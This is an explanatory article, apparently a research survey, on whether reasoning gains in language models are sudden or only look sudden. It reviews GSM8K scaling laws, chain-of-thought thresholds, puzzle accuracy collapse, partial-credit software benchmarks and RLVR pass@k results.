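GSM8K is a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take several steps to solve. In one, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model must calculate his total weekly distance. Scoring depends only on the final number, which here is 540.

Researchers have made two claims about sudden progress on such problems. The first is that models abruptly become able to solve them at a certain scale. The second, reported in 2022, is that *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the prompt leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, begins to help only in models with about 100 billion parameters. The two claims need different tests, though people often conflate them.

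### Pass rates in the Pythia models

Du and colleagues found that school maths scores stayed flat until pre-training loss fell below a threshold, but they tested smooth metrics only on multiple-choice exams. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (September 2025), Rylan Schaeffer and three co-authors measured GSM8K pass rates finely enough to detect any change within such a flat stretch. They used the open Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on up to 300 billion tokens. Including checkpoints from partway through training, the models span about five orders of magnitude of compute. The team picked 128 problems at random and aimed for 32,000 to 1 million samples per problem, with the most for the models that took the least compute to run.

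They fitted three laws to the results. The simplest depends only on training compute C:

−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

This formula adds a constant to the power law OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's coding scores, and it averages pass@k over problems before taking the logarithm. Each value of k has its own E₀, C₀ and α. E₀, the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, falls from about 2 at k = 1 to nearly zero at k = 100. The exponent α rises from about 0.12 at k = 1 to about 0.3 at k = 10,000, so a tenfold increase in compute removes about a quarter of the reducible error at k = 1 and about half at k = 10,000.

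The rounded constants in the paper give roughly these values:

| Compute, as a share of the largest model's | Pass@1 | Pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 0.003% | 16% |
| 1/10,000 | 0.02% | 42% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 67% |
| 1/100 | 0.4% | 83% |
| 1/10 | 0.9% | 91% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 96% |

A model in any of the first four rows would most likely score zero if it gave one answer to each of the 128 problems. The evidence for smooth growth is how closely the checkpoints follow the fitted curves, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe the fit as moderately good.

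The experiment covers the part of the pass@1 curve that used to look flat. It leaves out the climb from a few percent to more than half, although PaLM had already scored 57% by 2022. E₀ is also not a real ceiling, since a value of 2 would cap pass@1 at 14%, well below PaLM's score.

Very low pass rates on GSM8K are hard to interpret because the answers are plain numbers, which a model can guess. A program that guessed whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 at random would match an answer in that range about once in 1,000 tries, far more often than the weakest Pythia checkpoints answer correctly. Some of the early growth in pass rates may therefore come from better guesses, such as numbers of a plausible size, and this matters most for pass@10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues do not report checking the reasoning behind the correct answers.

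Their second law splits compute into the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

−log(pass@k) = E₀ + N₀/N^β + D₀/D^γ

The law in N and D fits the full range of checkpoints more tightly, but its errors are comparatively large for those that used the most compute. The compute law follows from it if developers always split their compute optimally between N and D. For a fixed budget, the optimal split satisfies βN₀/N^β = γD₀/D^γ. Both terms then shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, and 1/α = 1/β + 1/γ.

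A model that is too large or too small for its training data does worse than this. If β and γ were both 0.6, for example, a model ten times too large for its budget would have about twice the reducible error. Early checkpoints of large models are too large for the compute used so far, which may explain some of the scatter around the compute law.

The third law uses no measure of scale. Every GSM8K problem comes with a written solution, and G is the probability a model gives to that solution, averaged over problems:

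−log(pass@k) = E₀ + K₀ · (−log G)^κ

This law also fits more tightly than the compute law. Its E₀ falls toward zero and its exponent κ rises as k grows. A lucky guess doesn't raise G, so the close relation between G and the pass rate suggests that the early gains don't come only from better guessing. But G also rises when a model merely learns the style of the solutions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested each law's forecasts by fitting it to checkpoints below a compute limit and predicting the result for the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model. They then repeated this with higher limits. With the compute law, forecasts for k = 1 and k = 100 became reliable once the fit included checkpoints with about a hundredth of the target's compute. For k = 10,000, the fit needed checkpoints with about a thirtieth. The law with parameters and tokens needed checkpoints about as close to the target's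 compute as the compute law did. The constants of the likelihood law stabilised much earlier, on models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall. Using it to forecast an untrained model would also require forecasting G.

The compute law's error at k = 1 was about 10% of −log(pass@1), so if the true pass rate is 1.7%, the forecast could be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.5%. At k = 10,000 the relative error was larger but mattered less, because when the true pass@10,000 is 96%, even a 100% error in its logarithm moves the forecast by only about four points.

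This evidence all comes from one benchmark, one model family and one target model. In that setting, the flat stretch on GSM8K disappears under finer measurement, but whether the steep rise in larger models also disappears remains untested.

### Forecasts from expert solutions

The likelihood of a reference solution works less well for comparing models from different families. Patel and colleagues tried rBridge, a method that measures loss on an expert model's written reasoning and gives more weight to tokens to which the expert model assigned high probability. Its average correlation with reasoning scores was only 0.33, slightly below the 0.36 they found for web-text loss.

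A mixture of measures did much better. Patel and colleagues had three strong open models write solutions, then ran each candidate model over the last 1,000 tokens of every solution. At each token they recorded, among other things, the candidate's uncertainty, how highly it ranked the strong model's token, and whether that token was in its top five. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 *proxy metrics*. Like the likelihood of a known program, these metrics can separate models that all score zero.

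The team selected metrics using four of its six hard reasoning benchmarks and 60% of the models, then tested the rankings on the other two benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.54 for a single metric, 0.78 for a combination of three and 0.81 for all 80. The test included the models used for selection, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

Patel and colleagues also used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to forecast its accuracy at 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with web-text loss and 5.5 with compute. But this test used ten multiple-choice benchmarks. On the hard reasoning benchmarks they extrapolated only the proxy metrics, not accuracy, so nobody knows yet whether the method can predict when a model will begin to solve such problems.

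### The 2022 chain-of-thought result

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) compared two prompts that usually contained the same eight solved problems. One gave only the answers, and the other also gave the steps. In the paper's example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With the answers-only prompt, the model replies 27. With the prompt that includes steps, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

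On GSM8K, the larger models in three families scored as follows:

| Model | Parameters | Answers-only prompt | Prompt with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
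| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The gain depends on the model writing out its reasoning before the answer. When the largest LaMDA model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, or gave its reasoning after the answer, it scored about 6%, the same as with the answers-only prompt.

Wei, Wang and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only at about 100 billion parameters. The threshold in their own table is lower, since the technique already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion. The only model they tested between 8 and 62 billion parameters was Google's UL2, with 20 billion. The technique raised its score by 0.3 points, or about four problems out of 1,319.

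The crossing point also varies with the task. On MultiArith, a set of easier word problems, writing out steps raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 4.2% to 15.8%. On the algebra questions in the AQuA benchmark, it lowered LaMDA's score at every size. Wei and colleagues report in their survey of emergent abilities that writing out intermediate results helped models with as few as 40 million parameters when they were fine-tuned on eight-digit addition.

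### Two curves that cross

The survey counts a prompting technique as emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until models reach a certain size. This means that performance with the technique overtakes performance without it as models grow, which is a different claim from saying that an ability appears suddenly.

Rescaling can make a curve look flatter or steeper, but it can't change which of two curves is higher. Suppose a model's pass rate on a single problem is p with chain-of-thought prompting and q without it. If p is greater than q, then log p is greater than log q, and 1 − (1 − p)^k is greater than 1 − (1 − q)^k. The same holds for any measure that always rises with the pass rate, so the two curves cross at the same model size under all of them.

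A crossing does not require anything sudden, however. In this made-up example, each increase in model size multiplies the pass rate by 1.5 without steps and by 3 with them:

| Model | Without steps | With steps | Gain from steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 2.0% | 0.5% | −1.5 points |
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.5% | −1.5 points |
| 3 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 6.8% | 13.5% | +6.8 points |
| 5 (largest) | 10.1% | 40.5% | +30.4 points |

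Both pass rates grow at a constant rate, and a forecaster could have predicted the crossing from the first two models, even though the last column looks like an ability that switches on after the third.

Averaging over problems complicates the argument. Imagine a model with these pass rates on an easy and a hard problem:

| Prompt | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
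|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steps | 60% | 0.1% | 30% | 55% |
| With steps | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | Nearly 100% |

Chain-of-thought steps lower the score measured by pass@1 but raise it a great deal measured by pass@100. The point at which the steps start to help on a whole benchmark can therefore change with k, even though it can't change on any single problem.

Wei, Wang and colleagues recorded one answer per problem, choosing the most probable token at each step, so their scores don't show how far the crossing would move. This procedure also creates a threshold, because a correct answer earns no credit until the model's most probable tokens lead to it.

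### Smaller models and better data

*Reasoning with Language Model Prompting*, a 2022 survey, suggested that the threshold depends on the quality of the pre-training data as well as on model size. Results from later models fit this. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open models with at most 35 billion parameters. The one-third of models that benefited most from writing out steps gained an average of 69 points on GSM8K. They also cite a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that Microsoft's Phi models start to benefit earlier than others, though their gains then grow more slowly.

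Models with under a billion parameters can now solve some competition problems. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 950 million parameters that scored 15.5 on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. OLMo 2, with 1.48 billion parameters, scored 0.6. To choose the training data, Zhao and colleagues trained models with one dataset left out at a time, tracked the loss on samples of code, maths and general knowledge, and gave more weight to the datasets that helped most.

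The resulting model was trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, about 12% as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, and matched or beat it on several reasoning benchmarks. This shows that a model with far fewer than 100 billion parameters can benefit from written reasoning, though it doesn't isolate the effect of prompting, because further training taught the model to reason at length.

The crossing also depends on what counts as an answer without steps. When Ariel and colleagues asked for only the final answer on GSM8K, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and most of those contained reasoning. They therefore compared these replies with ones where they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after 16 tokens.

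In about a fifth of model pairs, which model gained more from writing out steps depended on whether the comparison was with requested or forced direct answers. On GSM8K, models that were better at answering directly tended to gain less from steps when compared with requested answers, but more when compared with forced ones. The 2022 comparison was probably less vulnerable to this problem because its prompts included examples with bare answers. In tests by Ariel and colleagues, five such examples cut the share of long replies from 44% to 4%.

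### Whether the steps improve suddenly

Wei and colleagues objected in 2022 that final-answer scoring doesn't explain the progress in the intermediate steps. This objection depends on the steps improving suddenly, but they did not measure whether that happens.

In 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues read 50 wrong GSM8K solutions by the largest LaMDA model and judged 46% to be almost correct, with a minor mistake such as a calculation error or one missing step. They also examined 45 errors by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and found that the 540-billion-parameter version fixed many of them. For example, one problem asked how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6, while the larger one first converted feet to inches. All these models are large, so their mistakes don't show when the reasoning steps began to improve.

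Wei, Wang and colleagues used a program to redo the arithmetic in the chain-of-thought solutions of UL2, a smaller model with 20 billion parameters. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, this raised its score from 12.5% to 28.3%, compared with 10.1% for the answers-only prompt. The model was therefore choosing the right operations much more often than it reached the right answer. On GSM8K, redoing the arithmetic added only 2.5 points, so most of the errors on those harder problems were not arithmetic mistakes.

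Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, scored every step on an artificial task. A model tracks four letters through as many as 24 swaps between boxes and writes down the full arrangement after each swap, which a program can check. The table compares the share of solutions whose steps were all correct up to a point partway through with the share of correct final answers on the longest problems, where guessing would score 4%:

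| Model | Steps correct partway through | Final answer correct after 24 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 15% | 3% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 54% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 85% | 42% |
| Qwen3 base, 0.6 billion | 22% | 6% |
| Qwen3 base, 1.7 billion | 53% | 3% |
| Qwen3 base, 4 billion | 97% | 84% |

In both families, the second-smallest model was much better at the steps than the smallest, but its final answers were still no better than guessing. If errors were independent, a model would need about 96% accuracy on each swap to get 42% of the 24-swap problems right. A model can therefore improve a good deal at the steps without its final answers improving.

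The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the step score includes shorter problems and stops before the end of the solution. The comparison also doesn't show that the steps improve gradually. In the versions of Qwen3 with further training, the share of solutions with correct steps rose from 22% at 0.6 billion parameters to 93% at 1.7 billion. Part of the 2022 objection therefore stands, because the steps themselves may improve steeply and nobody has explained why.

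Small models may also make less use of the steps they get right. Xin replaced one arrangement in a partly written solution with a wrong one and checked whether the rest of the solution followed from it. On problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to that point, the smallest Qwen3 base model followed the altered step 39% of the time and the 14-billion-parameter model 97% of the time. Some of this difference may come from mistakes small models make in the later steps. But if small models rely less on what they have written, this would partly explain why chain-of-thought prompting helps them so little.

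## Long puzzles and software tasks that count only if every step is right

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reports an "accuracy collapse", the reverse of emergence, in *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The models solved small puzzles but failed every time once the puzzles passed a certain size. Here the task grows while the model stays the same, but all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate a fall in accuracy as well as a rise.

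### The reported collapse

The experiment used four puzzles whose size N the researchers could adjust:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy reached about zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N discs to another peg, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 | 8 or 9 discs (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each color (24 moves) |
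| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for N = 3 | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack N blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to N | About 30 blocks |

A program checked each list of moves, and a single illegal move made the whole solution wrong, but a solution didn't have to be the shortest possible. Shojaee and colleagues analyzed about 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared the last two with versions that did not reason at length. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better. The reasoning versions were ahead on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on the largest.

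With only 25 attempts, a model with a true pass rate of 11% would still score zero about 5% of the time.

### What compounding explains

Ten discs need at least 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right with the same independent probability, its chance of solving the puzzle is:

| Discs | Moves | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
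| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve most five-disc puzzles and almost no nine-disc ones, even though its accuracy per move is the same. With 25 attempts at nine discs, it would fail every time in about 86% of cases.

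DeepSeek-R1's results fit this pattern. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. The same accuracy would give a success rate of about 3% at nine discs, so R1's failure in all 25 attempts there is not surprising.

Compounding also explains why the first mistake comes so early. At 99% accuracy per move, half of all attempts go wrong within 69 moves, however long the full solution is. Shojaee and colleagues found that on the ten-disc puzzle, the first error typically came around move 100, a tenth of the way through. This suggests roughly 99% accuracy per move rather than a sudden loss of the ability to solve the puzzle.

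On twelve discs, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50. If its accuracy per move were constant, the first error would come at about the same move for ten and twelve discs. Individual attempts vary a lot: at 99% accuracy per move, about 39% fail within 50 moves and 37% get past move 100. But if the difference is consistent across attempts, accuracy per move must fall as the puzzle grows.

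The River Crossing result needs another explanation. With three pairs, the first error came around move 4 of 11. A model with 99% accuracy per move would solve the whole puzzle about 90% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this puzzle but solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so models may have seen few examples in training.

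Compounding also doesn't explain why the models used fewer reasoning tokens as they approached the collapse. Token use rose with puzzle size, then fell, even though the models were mostly well below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In another test, Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. One would expect this if the models could already produce roughly the right method and made their mistakes while carrying it out.

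They also ran R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token, to test whether random sampling caused the errors. R1 then failed at eight discs, one disc earlier than with sampling. This is weak evidence against compounding. Each size of Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position, so a model at temperature zero gives essentially one answer per size. One failure is unsurprising at a size where sampled answers succeed 18% of the time, and the most probable move can still be wrong.

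### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

The best-known criticism is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Its clearest point is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. In a revised version, they kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and noted that most models already failed at three.

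Lawsen also argued that Tower of Hanoi solutions could exceed the models' output limits. An early draft assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at six or seven discs. Lawsen recalculated after readers pointed out that models don't do this. At about ten tokens per move, a single list fits within the limit for up to 12 or 13 discs, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight or nine.

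The corrected comment argues instead that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In one output from an outside replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Such misjudgment could explain some of the shortened reasoning, but not illegal moves in the middle of a solution. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first error on eight discs came after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later study of two of the puzzles, describes the reported failures as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences. The Tower of Hanoi tests in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) stop at eight discs, which avoids both the token limit and the unsolvable puzzles.

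Lawsen then asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm statistics. Writing a program avoids compounding errors because a computer carries out the 32,767 moves. But the program is a textbook exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that models have probably seen it in training. Writing it shows that a model knows the method but doesn't test whether the model can follow it without a mistake, as listing the moves does.

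The collapse on Tower of Hanoi therefore mostly disappears when each move is scored separately, although the early errors on twelve discs suggest that accuracy per move also declined. Nobody has published accuracy per move at each size for River Crossing, so it is unknown whether the failure there would also disappear.

### Small gains per step and much longer tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the compounding argument around. If errors compound, a small improvement per step should greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. With constant, independent accuracy p per step and no self-correction, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

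H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.09 percentage points, but it lets a model complete tasks about ten times longer with the same chance of success. On an ordinary graph, accuracy would look flat. A smooth metric can therefore hide progress near 100%, just as a thresholded score can hide it near zero. Progress is also hard to see when Tower of Hanoi results are reported by number of discs, because each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Cutting the error rate to a tenth adds only about three discs to the largest puzzle a model can solve.

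To measure this directly, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason before answering.

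All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, even though their first-turn scores were nearly the same.

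Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varying the share that were wrong. Even when the history had no errors, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that long inputs alone reduce accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this decline. But all these models, including the largest, did worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, because a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

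Self-conditioning breaks the independence assumption by making errors cluster in runs that have already gone wrong. It begins only after a mistake, so it can't change the chance of a flawless run. Suppose half of a model's 20-step runs are flawless and the other half average 80% accuracy per step. Overall accuracy per step is 90%, so the independence formula predicts that 12% of runs will be flawless, but 50% are. The fall in accuracy on long but correct histories has the opposite effect, making flawless runs rarer than early accuracy would suggest.

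Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue an existing pattern. Their context also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have contributed, since removing earlier history helped ordinary models too.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not add more than six. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176. If every step were equally hard, these results would correspond to accuracies of 99.95% and 99.99% per step, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would let a model add five times as many numbers. This comparison is rough because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups,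 and a real task rarely breaks into identical steps.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the puzzle collapse to errors in execution rather than reasoning. This fits the Tower of Hanoi, where models made many correct moves before failing and did no better when given the algorithm. It fits River Crossing less well, because an error on the fourth move leaves few moves over which small mistakes could build up.

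### Partial credit in software

Benchmarks for larger programming tasks often use the same strict rule. In *EngramBench*, Tan, Gu and colleagues (2026) object that it gives the same score to an agent that wrote 95% of the core logic and one that never got the database running. (An *agent* here is a model with tools for running commands and editing files.) They report only a partial-credit score, so their results don't show how the two scoring methods compare.

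Other benchmarks report both an all-or-nothing score and a partial score. The partial score is usually the share of *fail-to-pass* tests that pass. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) defines these as tests that fail before a change and should pass after it.

In Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBench*, agents had to build new features for Python projects. The full set has 200 tasks, each with at least ten fail-to-pass tests. To solve a task, an agent must pass all of them without breaking a sample of the tests that already passed:

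| Model and agent software | Average share of tests passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, OpenHands | 24.6% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenHands | 26.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, OpenHands | 30.1% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex, Codex | 41.7% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 43.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, OpenHands | 45.5% | 10.5% |

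Broadly the same systems do well on both scores, but the order of the top three is reversed. Those three solved similar numbers of tasks: 25, 22 and 21. The system with the highest partial score passes nearly twice the share of tests that the weakest system passes, and it solves three times as many tasks.

Multiplying the pass rates of individual tests badly underestimates these results. If ten tests were independent and each passed 45.5% of the time, an agent would pass all ten about 0.04% of the time, not 10.5%. Tests tend to pass or fail together because tests of the same feature rely on the same code and some tasks are much easier than others. Assuming independence is therefore much less accurate for software tests than for moves in a puzzle.

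Partial credit can also reveal differences that the strict score misses. In *SWE-EVO* (2025), a benchmark of long software updates, GPT-4.1 and the open model gpt-oss-120b both solved 2.08% of tasks. With partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 4.65% but gpt-oss-120b still scored 2.08%, which suggests that gpt-oss-120b earned no credit on the tasks it failed.

Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck (2026), in *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?*, report a larger contrast. They had agents rebuild eight Java applications in three ways:

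| Main model and input | Tests passed | Applications passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, old code | 65.8% | 3 of 8 |
| Kimi K2.5, design diagrams | 96.3% | 3 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, old code | 99.5% | 5 of 8 |

Between the first two rows, the partial score rises by 30 points and the strict score doesn't change. The partial score then rises by three more points, and two more applications are complete. This looks like the flat stretch followed by a jump in reports of emergence, but eight applications is a very small sample, and the number of tests differed between runs.

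In the same study, Calamo and colleagues calculate pass@k by treating the eight applications as eight attempts at one problem, which gives a pass@3 of 82% for the Kimi runs. Each run built each application only once, so the figure doesn't measure how often at least one of three attempts at the same application would succeed.

### Whether partial scores rise first

The most demanding of these benchmarks is *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026). An agent receives a working program and its manual, but not its source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The median task has 770 hidden tests.

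In the original results, from May 2026, none of nine models fully solved a single task, but their partial scores differed. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of tasks, Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, while the other six models never did. Across all models, 207 of the 1,800 attempts passed at least 75% of the tests. Within a week, Lieret (2026) announced that a task had been solved for the first time. GPT-5.5 solved it at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python.

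On ProgramBench, partial success came before complete success. Some version of this order was inevitable, because an agent can't pass every test without passing most of them. It would be more informative to find that a rise in the partial score predicts when complete solutions will start to appear.

Yang and colleagues advise against overinterpreting the partial score, because a single failed test can reveal a basic flaw and the share of tests passed does not reliably match the share of features that work. They consider the score useful only for comparing models. They removed tests that a dummy program could pass, which reduced one source of undeserved credit.

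None of these studies establishes whether partial scores predict later full solutions. They compare models from different companies, often with different agent software, at one point in time. Testing this would require both partial and all-or-nothing scores for a single family of models on the same tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* page has task-by-task results for 12 models, including the share of tests passed. Researchers could already use these results to check whether the first tasks that later models solved were the ones earlier models had come closest to solving.

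## Reasoning gains from reinforcement learning, measured by pass@k

Reinforcement learning can sharply raise a model's reasoning scores without making the model larger. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model writes several answers to each training problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The reward is usually all-or-nothing. This method produced reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

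Many researchers believed that RLVR teaches models new ways to reason, much as Go programs discover new strategies through practice. The usual evidence is a rise in pass@1. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged this interpretation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In one of their experiments, 150 steps of training raised the pass@1 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 34.5% to 74.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. But a rise in pass@1 can't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or now solves more often the problems it used to solve rarely.

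### Base models with many attempts

Repeated sampling can tell these two cases apart, as it did for small models. If the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, has a pass rate of 1% on a problem, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the base model solves the same problems as the trained model when it gets more attempts, training has made an existing ability more reliable.

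Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before and after RLVR. On six maths benchmarks, they drew 128 answers per problem for most and 1,024 for the AIME and AMC competitions. For code, they used LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, and extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The starting models for the code tests had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length.

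The trained models scored higher at k = 1 on every maths benchmark, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The code benchmarks showed the same pattern.

Longer training widened the gap. On 821 held-out problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

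| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point, or about seven problems. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Short runs do not always lower pass@256, since three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared finished slightly above the base model.

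The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a subset of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original had missed.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce and does not add new reasoning. They contrasted it with *distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they tried. This comparison is a useful control because it shows that pass@k can detect broader ability when training provides it.

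### How the curves cross

Since the higher pass rate on a single problem wins at every k, the curves for a whole benchmark can cross only if training raises the pass rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before training, the model's pass rates on them are 0.5 and 0.02. Afterwards they are 0.9 and 0.001:

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
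|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 128 | 96% | 56% |

The gain on the easier problem matters most at k = 1, because both models almost always solve that problem within a few attempts. The loss on the harder problem matters more as k grows at first, but it would barely matter with 10,000 attempts, when both models would score nearly 100%. A crossing therefore doesn't prove that the trained model has permanently lost an ability.

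Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, works out when training must produce such losses. In the theory, a model picks a strategy at random from a set shared across problems. The probabilities sum to 1, so raising one strategy's probability lowers that of at least one other. If every strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any gain in pass@1 lowers the pass rate on at least one problem.

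The curves must then cross if the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average success across the benchmark, because training moves probability away from those strategies. If a generally successful strategy also works on the hardest problems, the curves don't have to cross. This could explain why the base model overtakes the trained model in only some experiments. But Liu assumes a fixed set of strategies, so the theory can't show whether training ever creates a new one.

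### Lucky guesses

A large k can also reward guessing, as it does on GSM8K. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give the correct answer to about 64% of problems at least once in 1,024 attempts.

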